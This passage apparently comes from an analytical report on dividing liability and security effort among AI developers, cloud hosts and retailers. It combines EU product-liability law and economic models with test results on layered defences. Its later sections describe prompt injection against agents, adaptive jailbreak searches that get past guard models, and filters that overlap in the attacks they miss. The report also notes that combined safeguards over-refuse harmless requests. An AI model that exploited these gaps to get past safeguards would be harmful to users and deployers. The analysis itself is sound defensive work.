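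The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its new law on defective products, extends further up the supply chain. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products first put on the market or into service from that date. It imposes strict liability, so a company pays for the harm its defective product causes however careful it was. Software counts as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and AI developers count as manufacturers.

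Article 8 makes a manufacturer liable for a defective component that it built into its product or let someone else build in. The component's maker is liable too. If a model or filter makes an AI assistant defective, an injured person may therefore be able to claim from both the component's supplier and the company that sells the assistant. Article 12 makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable.

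Companies cannot limit by contract what they owe the injured person, but they can agree among themselves who ultimately pays, subject to national law. A CoSAI-style table could guide that agreement without weakening the injured person's claim. A manufacturer that uses a small company's software can also agree in advance not to recover its losses from that company.

The directive also limits several ways of shifting blame. A company cannot reduce its liability by pointing to an attacker who exploited a weakness in its product. When the technology makes a defect or its effect excessively hard to prove, a court must presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive's explanatory paragraphs give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. But a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design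 of the whole product, so a developer could still argue that the application gave its model too much access.

The retailer's leak would not qualify, because the directive leaves data leaks and breaches of privacy to other laws. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work. A closer fit would be an AI assistant that follows hidden instructions and deletes a user's family photos, if the user cannot restore them for free.

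### Rules that combine care standards with shared liability

Several companies can answer for the same kind of failure without splitting each loss. Guerra, Parisi and Pi proposed such a rule, manufacturer residual liability, for accidents caused by robots' decisions. The robot's operator pays if only the operator was careless, and the victim bears the loss if only the victim was careless. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

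In the retailer example, the operator would be the retailer, which could avoid paying for a leak by taking the care the law requires, such as restricting its agent's access to records. It would therefore compare the cost of those restrictions with the whole loss rather than a share of it. If the developer expects retailers to be careful, it knows that it will pay for the leaks that still occur, so it also faces the whole loss.

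In the model, when operators and victims are careful, the manufacturer chooses its research spending r to minimise r + K/r, where K/r is the expected loss from accidents. K depends on how much people use the robots, how likely accidents are and how much harm they do. Suppose r is in millions of dollars and K is 100. The manufacturer then spends $10 million on research and expected losses are $10 million, which gives the lowest possible total of $20 million. If the manufacturer had to pay only half the losses, it would spend about $7.1 million on research, and expected losses would rise to about $14.1 million.

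Only one party pays after any given accident, yet both the operator and the manufacturer have the right incentives. Holmstrom's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes nobody can observe how careful the team members were. Guerra and colleagues instead assume a court can judge how careful operators and victims were, and the court doesn't need to judge the manufacturer's research.

The rule is weak when operators are often careless, because the manufacturer then pays nothing. If courts set a standard for AI agents that few retailers meet, developers could expect to pay for few leaks. The model also treats the manufacturer as a single party, so it doesn't determine how a developer and a cloud company should divide the residual loss. Splitting it in half would recreate the problem of the $9 million leak between those two companies.

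Parisi (2023), in *Liability or No Liability*, extended the rule to any third party that controls a background risk, such as a toll road company that maintains the road and its lighting. He argued that the rule would also work through prices, because a supplier with a safer product expects to pay less compensation and can charge less, so even buyers who know nothing about safety tend to choose it. Guerra, Parisi and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Torts*, likewise suggest that the rule could drive unsafe technology out of the market.

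Another mixed rule, which the economist Lam applied to software security, combines a minimum standard with partial liability. An example with invented numbers shows why one might want both parts. Suppose attacks on a program cost its users $90,000 a year. The program's maker could cut those losses by two-thirds by spending $25,000 on testing. The users could cut whatever losses remained by a third by spending $3,000 to install updates promptly.

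If the maker pays for all losses, it does the testing, but users have no reason to install updates promptly. If the maker pays for half, users install them promptly, which lowers losses to $60,000. Testing would save another $40,000, but the maker would get only $20,000 of that, so it skips the testing. A standard that requires the testing, combined with liability for half the remaining losses, leads to both testing and prompt updates.

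For the retailer's agent, the standard might require the cloud company to run a filter of a certain quality. The cloud company and the retailer would then each pay half of the customers' losses. A regulator would find it difficult to know which filter is worth requiring when attackers keep changing their methods. Liability for half the losses would at least give the cloud company some reason to go beyond an outdated standard.

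### When sharing invites free riding

Courts often divide liability according to how much each party's conduct contributed to the risk. Guttel and Leshem showed that under strict liability this rule can leave every party taking too little care, even though it seems fair and seems to reward care.

Their example involves two component makers, but the numbers also fit the cloud company's filter and the retailer's limits. A leak costs $90,000 and occurs only if both controls fail. Each control has a one-third chance of failing if its owner takes care and a two-thirds chance otherwise. The expected loss is $40,000 if neither company takes care, $20,000 if one does and $10,000 if both do.

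Suppose taking care costs each company $16,000. The best outcome is for only one company to take care, because that prevents $20,000 of expected losses, while care by the second would prevent only another $10,000. But if both are careless, each expects to pay $20,000. If the cloud company alone takes care, it spends $16,000 and still expects to pay a third of the remaining losses, or about $6,700, for a total of about $22,700. So it stays careless, and so does the retailer.

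With the same numbers, one can work out what would happen if the cloud company alone had to pay for leaks. It would take care whenever care cost less than $20,000, and the retailer never would. Which rule produces more care depends on how much care costs:

| Cost of care per company | Best number of careful companies | Proportional sharing | One company pays for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $8,333 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
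| $8,333 to $10,000 | 2 | 1, if they coordinate | 1 |
| $10,000 to $13,333 | 1 | 1, if they coordinate | 1 |
| $13,333 to $20,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Over $20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the loss between the two companies protects customers better when precautions are cheap, because both companies then have a reason to take them. When precautions are expensive, making one company pay the whole loss works better, because a share of it would be too small to motivate either company. When the cost is in between, each company would rather the other took precautions, and without coordination both may take them or neither may.

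Sharing liability can also lead to too much care. Suppose the two companies hold separate copies of the customer records, and a failure at either causes a leak. With the same probabilities, the expected loss is $80,000 if neither takes care, $70,000 if one does and $50,000 if both do. If both took care, they would spend $32,000 to prevent $30,000 of losses. Both do so anyway, because care also shifts liability onto the other company. They spend too much by Guttel and Leshem's measure, though customers are safer.

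Companies could reduce the free riding by contract. In the example with the filter and the limits, the cloud company could pay the retailer $4,000 to take care. This would produce the best outcome, and both would have lower costs than if neither took care. Guttel and Leshem assume that such contracts are impossible or too expensive. A cloud company and its customer do have a contract, although the cloud company would need evidence that the retailer had taken care. A developer and a retailer may have no contract.

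A court could also depart from proportional shares by making a careless company pay the entire loss whenever the other had been careful. If care cost $16,000, one company would then take care, as it should. But the careful company would pay nothing after a leak, even though its control had also failed. Guttel and Leshem describe this as a conflict between fairness and efficiency. Another drawback is that if care cost $12,000, the rule would lead both companies to take care when one would be enough.

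A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if its care fell below a set standard, deals with free riding more directly. In Guttel and Leshem's example, two parties can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 20 each, and one would bear 90 percent of the liability and the other 10 percent. The first spends 20 to avoid paying 90. If the second didn't also spend 20, it would be the only negligent party and would owe the full 100, so it spends the 20 too. The shares therefore don't affect what either party spends, provided that courts set the standard correctly. The companies can both be answerable for the same leak, and neither can rely on the other's care.

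Putting the whole loss on one company can cause the opposite problem from free riding. *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman, 2024) studies a supply chain in which one company's failure makes every later company fail too. Each company invests beforehand to lower its own chance of failing. Under a "disruptor-pays" rule, the first company to fail pays for all the losses that follow.

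They proved that this rule can be wasteful without limit. If the largest losses come at the end of a long chain, all the earlier companies invest heavily to avoid paying for them, and their total spending can exceed the losses. Each would have to pay for the late losses even if a later company would probably have failed anyway. Every efficient rule in their model therefore leaves part of the loss with later companies, which would otherwise have no stake in failures that start before them.

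Here a single payer raises total effort too far. The result applies poorly to the email attack, because later companies in the model cannot rescue the chain, whereas the retailer can with its address rule.

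## The case that it depends on how efforts combine

In the earlier examples, making one company pay for a leak sometimes leads to more care and sometimes to less. A third position is that whether one owner or several is better depends on how the companies' precautions work together.

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes to it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that it can instead depend on the smallest contribution or on the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems and illustrated it with the walls of a city:

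- Under total effort, protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when many builders strengthen the same wall.
- With a weakest link, protection depends on the smallest effort, as when attackers climb over the lowest stretch of the wall.
- With a best shot, protection depends on the largest effort, as when the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

The cloud company and the retailer could be in any of these situations. If engineers from both companies write rules for a single email filter, their efforts add up. If each company keeps its own copy of the customer records, a thief needs only the less secure copy, so the records' security depends on the smaller effort. If each runs its own filter, and the weaker one catches nothing that the stronger one misses, only the larger effort counts.

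If the companies' efforts are x₁ and x₂, their combined effort F is x₁ + x₂ under total effort, max(x₁, x₂) under best shot and min(x₁, x₂) under weakest link. Hirshleifer (1985) repeated the weakest-link formula in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, which corrected a diagram in the original article. Sandler (2006) reviewed how researchers have used the distinction to study military alliances, counterterrorism and the spread of weapons, and showed that the three ways of combining effort can call for very different policies.

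### When each company bears its own loss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leak costs the cloud company $4 million and the retailer $4 million, including whatever they pay their customers. A unit of effort costs the cloud company $1 million and the retailer $2 million. The chance of avoiding a leak is

P = 1 − e^(−F)

A leak is certain with no effort, and each additional 0.69 units of F halves the chance of a leak. An F of 0.69 therefore gives 50 percent protection, 1.39 gives 75 percent and 2.08 gives 87.5 percent.

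In Varian's model, each company considers only its own loss and its own costs. If company i loses vᵢ in a leak and pays cᵢ per unit of effort, it chooses the effort xᵢ that makes P × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ as large as possible. Under total effort, it stops when a little more effort would save it only what that effort costs:

vᵢ × e^(−F) = cᵢ

For the cloud company this means 4 × e^(−F) = 1, so it wants F to reach 1.39. The retailer pays twice as much per unit, so it wants F to reach only 0.69. The cloud company does all the work, because it keeps adding effort until F is 1.39, and by then the retailer has no reason to add any. Halving the remaining risk would save the retailer $500,000 but cost it $1.39 million. Varian showed that, in general, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does everything and the others free ride.

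The result is 75 percent protection, which is too little for the two companies taken together. A leak costs them $8 million in total, so the best F solves 8 × e^(−F) = 1. This gives F = 2.08, or 87.5 percent protection, with the cloud company doing all the work because it can do it for less. The cloud company stops at F = 1.39 because it ignores what a leak costs the retailer.

The company for which the work is more expensive may also end up doing it. If a leak cost the retailer $10 million instead of $4 million, the retailer would have the higher ratio of benefit to cost. It would put in 1.61 units for $3.22 million, and the cloud company would do nothing, even though it could do the same work for half the price.

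Varian treated the best-shot case as equivalent to total effort, with the cloud company again providing 1.39 units. But Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, proved that a best-shot game can have several stable outcomes, each with a different company doing all the work. The example has two such outcomes. Suppose the retailer already runs a filter with an effort of 0.69, which gives 50 percent protection. The cloud company cannot add to that effort, since only the better filter counts. Raising protection to 75 percent would save the cloud company only $1 million, but it would have to spend $1.39 million on its own filter. It therefore leaves filtering to the retailer, although it could do it better and more cheaply.

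Naming one owner helps here because it settles which company acts. A payment can also settle that. In one of Cornes and Hartley's examples, a player who expects to provide the good alone gives half its income to the other player, who then provides more of it, and both are better off.

When protection depends on the weakest link, meaning the lower of the two efforts, neither company gains by doing more than the other. Each matches the other's effort up to its own limit, which is 1.39 for the cloud company and 0.69 for the retailer, so any equal level from zero to 0.69 is stable. The highest of these levels gives 50 percent protection, but it is also stable for both companies to do nothing.

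Varian expected the companies to reach the best stable outcome, since both prefer it. Cornes and Hartley were less confident, noting that experiments have not supported this assumption.

Even the best stable outcome falls short of the optimum. Both companies have to pay for every improvement, so a unit of protection costs $3 million, and the optimal level solves 8 × e^(−x) = 3. That is 0.98 units each, or 62.5 percent protection. This optimum is lower than the 87.5 percent under total effort because protection costs more when both companies have to provide it.

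The effect of adding a layer also depends on how efforts combine. Suppose the model developer joins the other two, would also lose $4 million in a leak, and pays $3 million per unit of effort. Under total effort, it free rides and protection stays at 75 percent. With a weakest link, it will provide only 0.29 units, so protection falls from 50 to 25 percent at best. More generally, Varian showed that when companies value protection equally but have different costs, adding companies tends to make a system more reliable under total effort and less reliable with a weakest link, because the company with the lowest cost per unit of effort sets the level of protection under total effort and the one with the highest sets it with a weakest link.

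Crowding out, in which one company's extra effort leads another to cut back, also depends on how efforts combine. When safety depends on total effort, the cloud company cuts one unit of effort for each unit the retailer adds, until it has none left to cut. When safety depends on the weakest link, extra effort by the company doing less leads the other to do more.

Cornes and Hartley studied the cases in between with a formula whose simplest version is

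F = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ (rho) is 1, this is total effort. It approaches a best shot as ρ rises without limit and a weakest link as ρ falls without limit. When ρ is below zero, more effort by one company makes the other's effort more productive. If ρ is low enough, this effect outweighs the temptation to free ride.

### Who should pay for a leak

Under total effort, the remedy is to charge the company with the lowest cost of effort for everyone's loss. If the cloud company has to compensate the retailer for its $4 million, it chooses the effort that makes

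4 × P − 4 × (1 − P) − x₁

as large as possible. It then stops when 8 × e^(−F) = 1, which is the optimum of 2.08 units. The retailer gets its whole loss back and does nothing, but it shouldn't be doing anything anyway. The same rule works with a best shot, where it also removes the outcome in which the more expensive company does the job.

A common principle in the economics of accident law is that the least-cost avoider, here the cloud company, should bear the loss. The principle holds in the total-effort case, but Varian cited Steven Shavell's caution that it is correct only in rather special circumstances.

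Choosing the wrong company can be worse than having no rule. If the retailer had to pay for both losses, it would provide 1.39 units at a cost of $2.77 million. Protection would stay at 75 percent but cost twice as much as before. The two companies' combined spending and expected losses would be $4.77 million, compared with $3.39 million if each bore its own loss and $3.08 million if the cloud company paid for both.

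With a weakest link, making one company fully compensate the other removes all protection. If the cloud company compensates the retailer, the retailer has no reason to secure its copy of the records, so it stops. The cloud company then stops too, because its effort is useless when a thief can take the records from the retailer. Making the retailer compensate the cloud company fails in the same way.

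| Who bears the loss | Protection, total effort | Spending, total effort | Protection, weakest link | Spending, weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company bears its own | 75% | $1.39 million | 50% at best | $2.08 million |
| Cloud company pays for both | 87.5% | $2.08 million | 0% | $0 |
| Retailer pays for both | 75% | $2.77 million | 0% | $0 |
| Optimum | 87.5% | $2.08 million | 62.5% | $2.94 million |

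The retailer gives up because the cloud company compensates it for its loss. If the cloud company instead paid the extra $4 million to a public fund, the retailer would still bear its own loss and would not give up. But protection would not rise above 50 percent, because the retailer's effort sets the limit. It would work better to fine the retailer about $1.3 million per leak, paid to the fund. The retailer would then be willing to provide 0.98 units, and the cloud company would match that.

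Holmstrom's solution, in which each company faces the whole loss, would lead the companies to spend too much. With $8 million at stake for each, the retailer would be willing to provide 1.39 units and the cloud company would match it. They would spend $4.16 million in total, $1.22 million more than at the optimum, and the extra spending would reduce expected losses by only $1 million.

Varian proposes a negligence rule for the weakest-link case. Suppose a court requires 0.98 units of effort from each company, and a company that falls short must pay the other's loss as well as its own. If the cloud company meets the standard, the retailer has $8 million at stake whenever it falls short. With that much at stake, it would be willing to provide up to 1.39 units, so it meets the standard. It stops at 0.98 because the cloud company's effort limits protection beyond that point. The same reasoning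 applies to the cloud company, so protection reaches 62.5 percent.

Other stable outcomes may remain, and Varian suggested that the legal standard would lead the companies to the right one. In the example, the compensation also helps lead them there. If both did nothing, the cloud company could spend $0.98 million to meet the standard and then recover its $4 million loss from the retailer, which would be the only careless party. The retailer would then have to meet the standard as well.

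The retailer has a small reason to resist this rule. Compared with the best voluntary outcome, its spending and expected losses rise by about $75,000, while the cloud company's fall by about $212,000. If the cloud company paid the retailer $100,000 to accept the standard, both would gain. Without such a payment, a voluntary industry standard could fail because the retailer, whose effort matters most, might reject it.

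A negligence rule for two copies of the records closely resembles CoSAI's rule of one owner per control. The cloud company is responsible for its copy and the retailer for its own, and neither pays for the other's loss if it has done its part. Exclusive accountability can therefore work when security depends on the weakest link, if somebody sets the standard and checks that it is met, but making one company pay the whole cost of the leak does not work.

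Varian noted that the argument for a negligence rule works however efforts combine, including under total effort. In the example, the court would require 2.08 units from the cloud company and none from the retailer.

### When one company acts first

So far the companies have chosen their efforts at the same time. In an AI product, the cloud company often builds its filter first, and the retailer then decides what to add. Varian proved that under total effort, choosing efforts in sequence never makes a system more reliable and can make it less reliable.

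The cloud company would provide 1.39 units if both companies moved at once. If it moves first, it can do nothing and leave the retailer to provide 0.69 units. It then spends nothing and expects to lose $2 million from leaks, compared with $2.39 million in losses and spending if it did the work itself. The retailer spends $1.39 million, the same amount the cloud company would have spent, so total spending is unchanged while the chance of a leak doubles from 25 to 50 percent.

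If the retailer moves first, it does nothing, and the cloud company provides its usual 1.39 units. Varian concluded that the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost should move first. An AI supply chain has the opposite order if the upstream company, which moves first, has the higher ratio.

The result holds only if the cloud company can commit to doing nothing. A retailer that expects the cloud company to improve its filter after a few leaks may wait rather than step in. Making the cloud company pay for both losses also removes the advantage of moving first, because a retailer that gets full compensation will not step in.

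Moving in sequence helps when safety depends on the weakest link. The cloud company knows that the retailer will match its effort up to 0.69 units, so it provides 0.69 units, and the companies avoid the worse outcomes in which each waits for the other.

### Limiting the damage instead of preventing it

A company can also prepare for a leak it fails to prevent. The retailer could delete old customer records, for example, so that a thief finds fewer. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang added this option to Varian's three games in *Secure or Insure?* (2008) and called it self-insurance. Unlike an insurance policy, self-insurance reduces the harm itself. Their standard example is keeping backups.

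Each of N players in their model chooses a level of protection e and a level of self-insurance s, both between 0 and 1. A player with starting wealth M ends up with

M − p × L × (1 − s) × (1 − H) − b × e − c × s

where p is the chance of an attack, L is the loss, H is the protection that everyone's efforts produce together, and b and c are the costs of full protection and full self-insurance. A player's self-insurance works whatever the others do, while its protection depends on them.

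Under total effort, H is the average of everyone's protection, so a player gets only 1/N of the benefit of its own effort. In a group of three, a player gains from protecting only if the expected loss, p × L, is more than three times the cost of protection. If self-insurance cost more than protection, a planner acting for the whole group would want everyone to protect whenever the expected loss exceeded the cost of protection.

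When security depends on the least protected company, self-insurance lets companies stop depending on each other. Suppose the expected loss is $10 million, full protection costs $2 million and full self-insurance costs $4 million. Full protection is cheaper if every company adopts it. But by Grossklags and colleagues' formula, if the least protected company has less than 75 percent of full protection, the others do better to drop protection and self-insure.

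They found that even a slight fear of this can ruin cooperation in a large group. Using the same numbers, suppose each other company has a 5 percent chance of doing nothing. In a group of three, the chance that at least one of the other two does nothing is about 10 percent. Protecting then costs a company about $3 million, including expected losses, and is still better than insuring. In a group of twenty, the chance is 62 percent, protecting costs about $8.2 million, and everyone insures instead.

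When a company switches from protection to self-insurance, its budget can grow even as the shared protection disappears. The effect on customers depends on the type of self-insurance. Deleting old records protects them too, but backups don't help a customer whose address has leaked.

In the best-shot case, Grossklags and colleagues found no stable outcome in which anyone protects. Players protect when nobody else does and free ride when somebody does, so they keep switching. This seems too pessimistic. By Cornes and Hartley's reasoning, one player can protect while the others free ride, and none gains by switching. The difficulty is agreeing on who protects. Grossklags and colleagues also found that a planner would have one player protect fully, unless self-insurance was very cheap. They warned that requiring full protection from everyone would waste money in this case, and that employees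 might come to ignore the policy.

### Attackers who choose their target

The chance of a leak in these games depends only on what the defenders do. Adding an attacker who can look for weaknesses changes the results.

Grossklags and colleagues modelled one such attacker in a game called "weakest target". The attacker strikes whoever has the least protection and leaves the others unharmed. The game fits many retailers with similar email agents better than it fits the layers in one product. Each retailer wants to be slightly safer than the least protected one, so they keep trying to outdo each other. In almost all the settings the researchers tried, the players put in more effort than was best for the group, because much of it only pushed the attack onto somebody else. A planner would leave one target almost undefended, perhaps a decoy system built for the purpose, and have the rest put in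 very little effort.

An attacker also weighs costs against gains. In Varian's model, protection depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit prevails. If the defender has the lower ratio, it makes just enough effort to deter the attacker, who gives up. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker still keeps attacking.

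Liability can determine whether an attacker gives up. Suppose an attacker pays $1 million per unit of effort and would gain $5 million from a leak, a cost-to-gain ratio of 0.2. If a cloud company faces only its own $4 million loss, its cost-to-loss ratio is 0.25, and the attacker does not give up. If the company must also cover the retailer's loss, its ratio falls to 0.125 and the attack is no longer worthwhile.

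Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed a contest in which one defender has to hold n points and an attacker needs to break through at only one. Each side has a fixed budget on average, X for the defender and Y for the attacker, and whoever commits more to a point wins it. When X is at least n × Y, the defender succeeds with probability

1 − (n × Y) / (2 × X)

A defender that must hold n points does as well as if it had one point to hold against an attacker with n times the budget. A defender with six times the attacker's budget succeeds 92 percent of the time with one point and 75 percent of the time with three. To get back to 92 percent with three points, it must triple its budget.

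The defender's best strategy is to spend the same amount on every point, while the attacker puts everything into one point chosen at random. In an experiment Kovenock reports in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, attackers mostly did this when the higher bid always won. Separate companies cannot move money between layers as a single defender can, so one of them may leave its point weaker than the rest. The attacker then has no need to choose at random.

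If the attacker instead has to beat all three defences, swapping the two sides in the formula gives a defender with six times the budget a 97 percent chance of success. Adding a layer therefore helps the defender when an attack has to get through every layer, but hurts when each layer gives the attacker another way in.

Attackers can free ride as well. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, studied a group of attackers that needs only one success against a group of defenders that is only as strong as its weakest member. Only one attacker is active in any stable outcome, and that attacker isn't necessarily the one with the most to gain.

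### Effort as a single number, and costs that everyone knows

These models represent all of a company's effort as a single number. In the earlier example with 100 malicious emails, the retailer's $5,000 address rule did more good than its $100,000 filter, but if effort is measured only by spending, the filter counts as 20 times the effort. The same company's safety can also depend on the weakest link for one kind of attack and on total effort for another. Varian acknowledged that many systems mix the three cases.

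The assumption that each unit of effort costs the same also probably exaggerates free riding. If each additional unit cost the cloud company more than the last, it might stop early enough to leave some cheap precautions that the retailer would still find worth taking.

The models also assume that everyone knows everyone's costs. Under total effort, a lawmaker needs to know only which company has lower costs, because a company that pays for all the losses can work out how much to do. Under the negligence rule for a weakest link, a court needs to know the retailer's actual costs to set the right standard. If the retailer's cost per unit were $4 million instead of $2 million, that standard would fall from 0.98 to 0.47 units.

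The companies may not know each other's costs either. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*, studied a weakest-link game in which each participant knows only its own costs, and found that even the best stable outcome is inefficient. A retailer that doesn't know how hard it is for a developer to make a model more resistant may do less for fear of being the only one making an effort.

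The optimum in the worked example counts only the two companies' losses. If a leak also cost customers $8 million that nobody repaid, the best level under total effort would rise from 2.08 to 2.77 units. A cloud company that had to pay for both companies' losses would still choose 2.08 units.

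## How the layers' defences combine in practice

How responsibility should be divided depends on whether real jailbreaks and prompt injections fit the total-effort, weakest-link or best-shot model. Researchers and AI companies have run tests that help determine which one fits. The most useful tests compare results with and without a defence, or record whether two defences miss the same attacks.

### The arithmetic of three layers

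Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer's training misses 10 percent of attacks, the cloud company's filter misses 20 percent and the retailer's own checks miss 50 percent. If an attack has to get past all three and their misses are independent, it succeeds 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 percent of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this multiplication as the claim behind layered defence, and adds that it needs correcting when the misses are not independent.

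The correction can be large. If every attack that beats the training also beats the filter and the checks, 10 percent of attacks succeed, the same as with the developer's training alone. If each layer instead guards a separate way in, an attacker needs to beat only one. All three layers hold 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36 percent of the time, so 64 percent of attacks succeed.

Independent misses correspond to total effort, complete overlap to a best shot, and separate ways in come close to a weakest link. What a company gains by improving its own layer differs greatly between them:

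| How an attack succeeds | Success rate | If the developer halves its misses | If the retailer halves its misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It beats the developer, who works alone | 10% | 5% | No retailer layer |
| It beats all three layers, which miss independently | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| It beats all three layers, which miss the same attacks | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| It beats any one layer | 64% | 62% | 46% |

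If a developer is the only layer of defence and misses 100 of every 1,000 attacks, halving its misses prevents 50 attacks. If a filter and other checks together stop 90% of attacks, independently of the developer, the same work prevents only 5. A developer that pays for each attack that gets through every layer then has a tenth of the financial incentive to do the work.

Some of that reduction in effort is sensible, since the work prevents fewer leaks. The danger is that all three companies can reason the same way. If the developer alone lets its misses double to 20 percent, the share of attacks that succeed rises only from 1 to 2 percent. The effect is the same if only the cloud company or only the retailer lets its misses double. If all three do, 8 percent of attacks succeed.

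### Whether layers miss the same attacks

For two layers that examine the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that get past both as

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With miss rates of 10 and 20 percent, 2 percent of attacks get past both layers if ρ is zero. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to 5.6 percent. At 0.67, the highest correlation these two miss rates allow, it reaches 10 percent and the weaker layer contributes nothing.

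Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for defences that check what an agent is about to do. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which the defences should have blocked. One defence was a set of 174 fixed patterns that software compares with the text of the action. The other four were language models that each read the action and gave a verdict.

The fixed patterns missed 13.4 percent of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5 percent. Both missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 percent both missed 5.2 percent, compared with the 1.1 percent expected under independence. Yang's measure converts a joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers. By this measure, the patterns and one judge were equivalent to about 2 layers, and the two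 judges to about 1.3.

If the cloud company and the retailer each use a language model to judge the agent's actions, they may pay for two checks and get little more protection than one would provide. A fixed rule about where the agent can send replies complements a model judge better than a second judge does.

Yang also found that a defence's score on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other defences. Adding a pack of patterns for cloud systems cut the fixed patterns' miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, counting a request for human review as a miss. Yet the pack caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges plus the original patterns. A crude blocklist missed 86 percent of dangerous actions by itself, but it caught a few that the judges had let through.

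This weakens the case for one owner per control, which relies on testing controls separately. The owner of the patterns could report a 20 percent improvement and earn a bonus for it, although customers would be no safer. Somebody would have to test all the defences together to notice this, and a table of separate owners does not assign that job to anyone.

Some of Yang's results depend on how one counts requests for human review. When these count as misses, adding the fixed patterns to three judges stops 86 more actions, summed over the four possible groups of three, and adding a fourth judge stops 22 more. When they count as catches, the figures are 31 and 21. More importantly, nobody in the test adapted the attacks to the defences. The patterns missed more than half of a set of actions from areas they did not target, and an attacker who knows the patterns can write actions that avoid matching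 them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attackers. They tested seven safeguards, separately and together, on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. With no safeguard, an automated search through 30 rounds of prompts got harmful answers 74 percent of the time. A guard model, which classifies prompts and answers, cut this to 3 percent. One other safeguard cut it to 65 percent, and the other five made no measurable difference. Against this attacker, the set of seven was nearly a best-shot defence, in which the strongest safeguard provides all the protection.

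The guard model, the best safeguard, did well against the automated search, but a language model that rewrote its own prompts got past it 19 percent of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. A company that had stopped maintaining its other safeguards because of the first result would have been relying on results from one type of attack.

The researchers also attacked each safeguard separately and compared which harmful requests got through. The overlap between any two safeguards was not measurably greater than the overlap between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, which had a correlation of 0.62. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful answers are easier to get than others, with any safeguard or none. Using safeguards of different designs does not remove this cause of overlap.

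Adding layers also blocks more legitimate requests, because any one layer can stop a request. Three independent filters that each wrongly block 1 percent of customers' messages together block about 3 percent. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the combined safeguards refused 83 percent of harmless requests, when the separate measurements had suggested 60 percent. Some of those requests covered the same subjects as harmful ones, so ordinary customers would probably be refused less often. Still, the retailer loses sales to false alarms from filters it does not control, which gives it a reason to ask for fewer filters.

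### Harmful answers

A visitor who tries to get malicious software from the retailer's chat window has to get past the model's training and any filters on its input and output. The best-documented filters are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two, which the company trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it. The input filter can also catch attempts to evade the output filter. A single company designed each filter to cover gaps in the other.

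Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this with a filter that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A first filter, which needs little compute, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second filter that needs more. They also added linear probes, which are simple calculations on the model's internal activity. The combined system uses a fortieth of the compute needed to run the second filter on all traffic, and refuses 0.05 percent of real traffic.

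In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found an attack that produced answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. An attack that worked on seven of the eight would not have counted, so this is stronger evidence against a universal jailbreak than against narrower ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives some idea of how much training and filters each contribute. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Without the extra safeguards, the model refused 90.3 percent of malicious requests to a coding agent, in a test of 61 requests repeated ten times each. With Fable's safeguards on, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan tried to get useful information on 200 harmful or borderline hacking questions and succeeded on two, both borderline. The tests used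 different questions, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

The filters make the product less useful even to people with no interest in hacking. When the filters flag a request as related to hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead of Fable 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, notes that Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points this way on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks unrelated to hacking.

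The company that runs the model, either the developer or a cloud company that hosts the model itself, can prevent harmful answers with the least effort. Only a company with access to the model's internal activity can use probes, and a single set of filters serves every application. If the retailer did the filtering instead, it would have to build a filter for subjects that its customers never ask about.

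The retailer's effort also does little to protect the people whom the malicious software would harm. The retailer could limit its chat window to questions about orders, but a visitor who fails there can try any other application that uses the same model. Protection therefore depends on the weakest application, unless a filter around the model covers them all. This makes it reasonable to give the job solely to the company running the model. The main risk is that the company might come to rely on its filters and neglect the model's own refusal training.

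### Injected agents: training and filters

A prompt injection usually has to get past several layers too, and developers have made rapid progress on the model's part of this.

Gray Swan tests models with 1,804 attacks from public competitions, across 37 tasks. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 tries succeeds 1.0 percent of the time against Fable 5.1, which had its standard misuse filters on but no protection specific to prompt injection. The rate is 9.2 percent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24 and 53 percent for most others. A retailer can therefore avoid a large share of successful attacks just by choosing a more resistant model.

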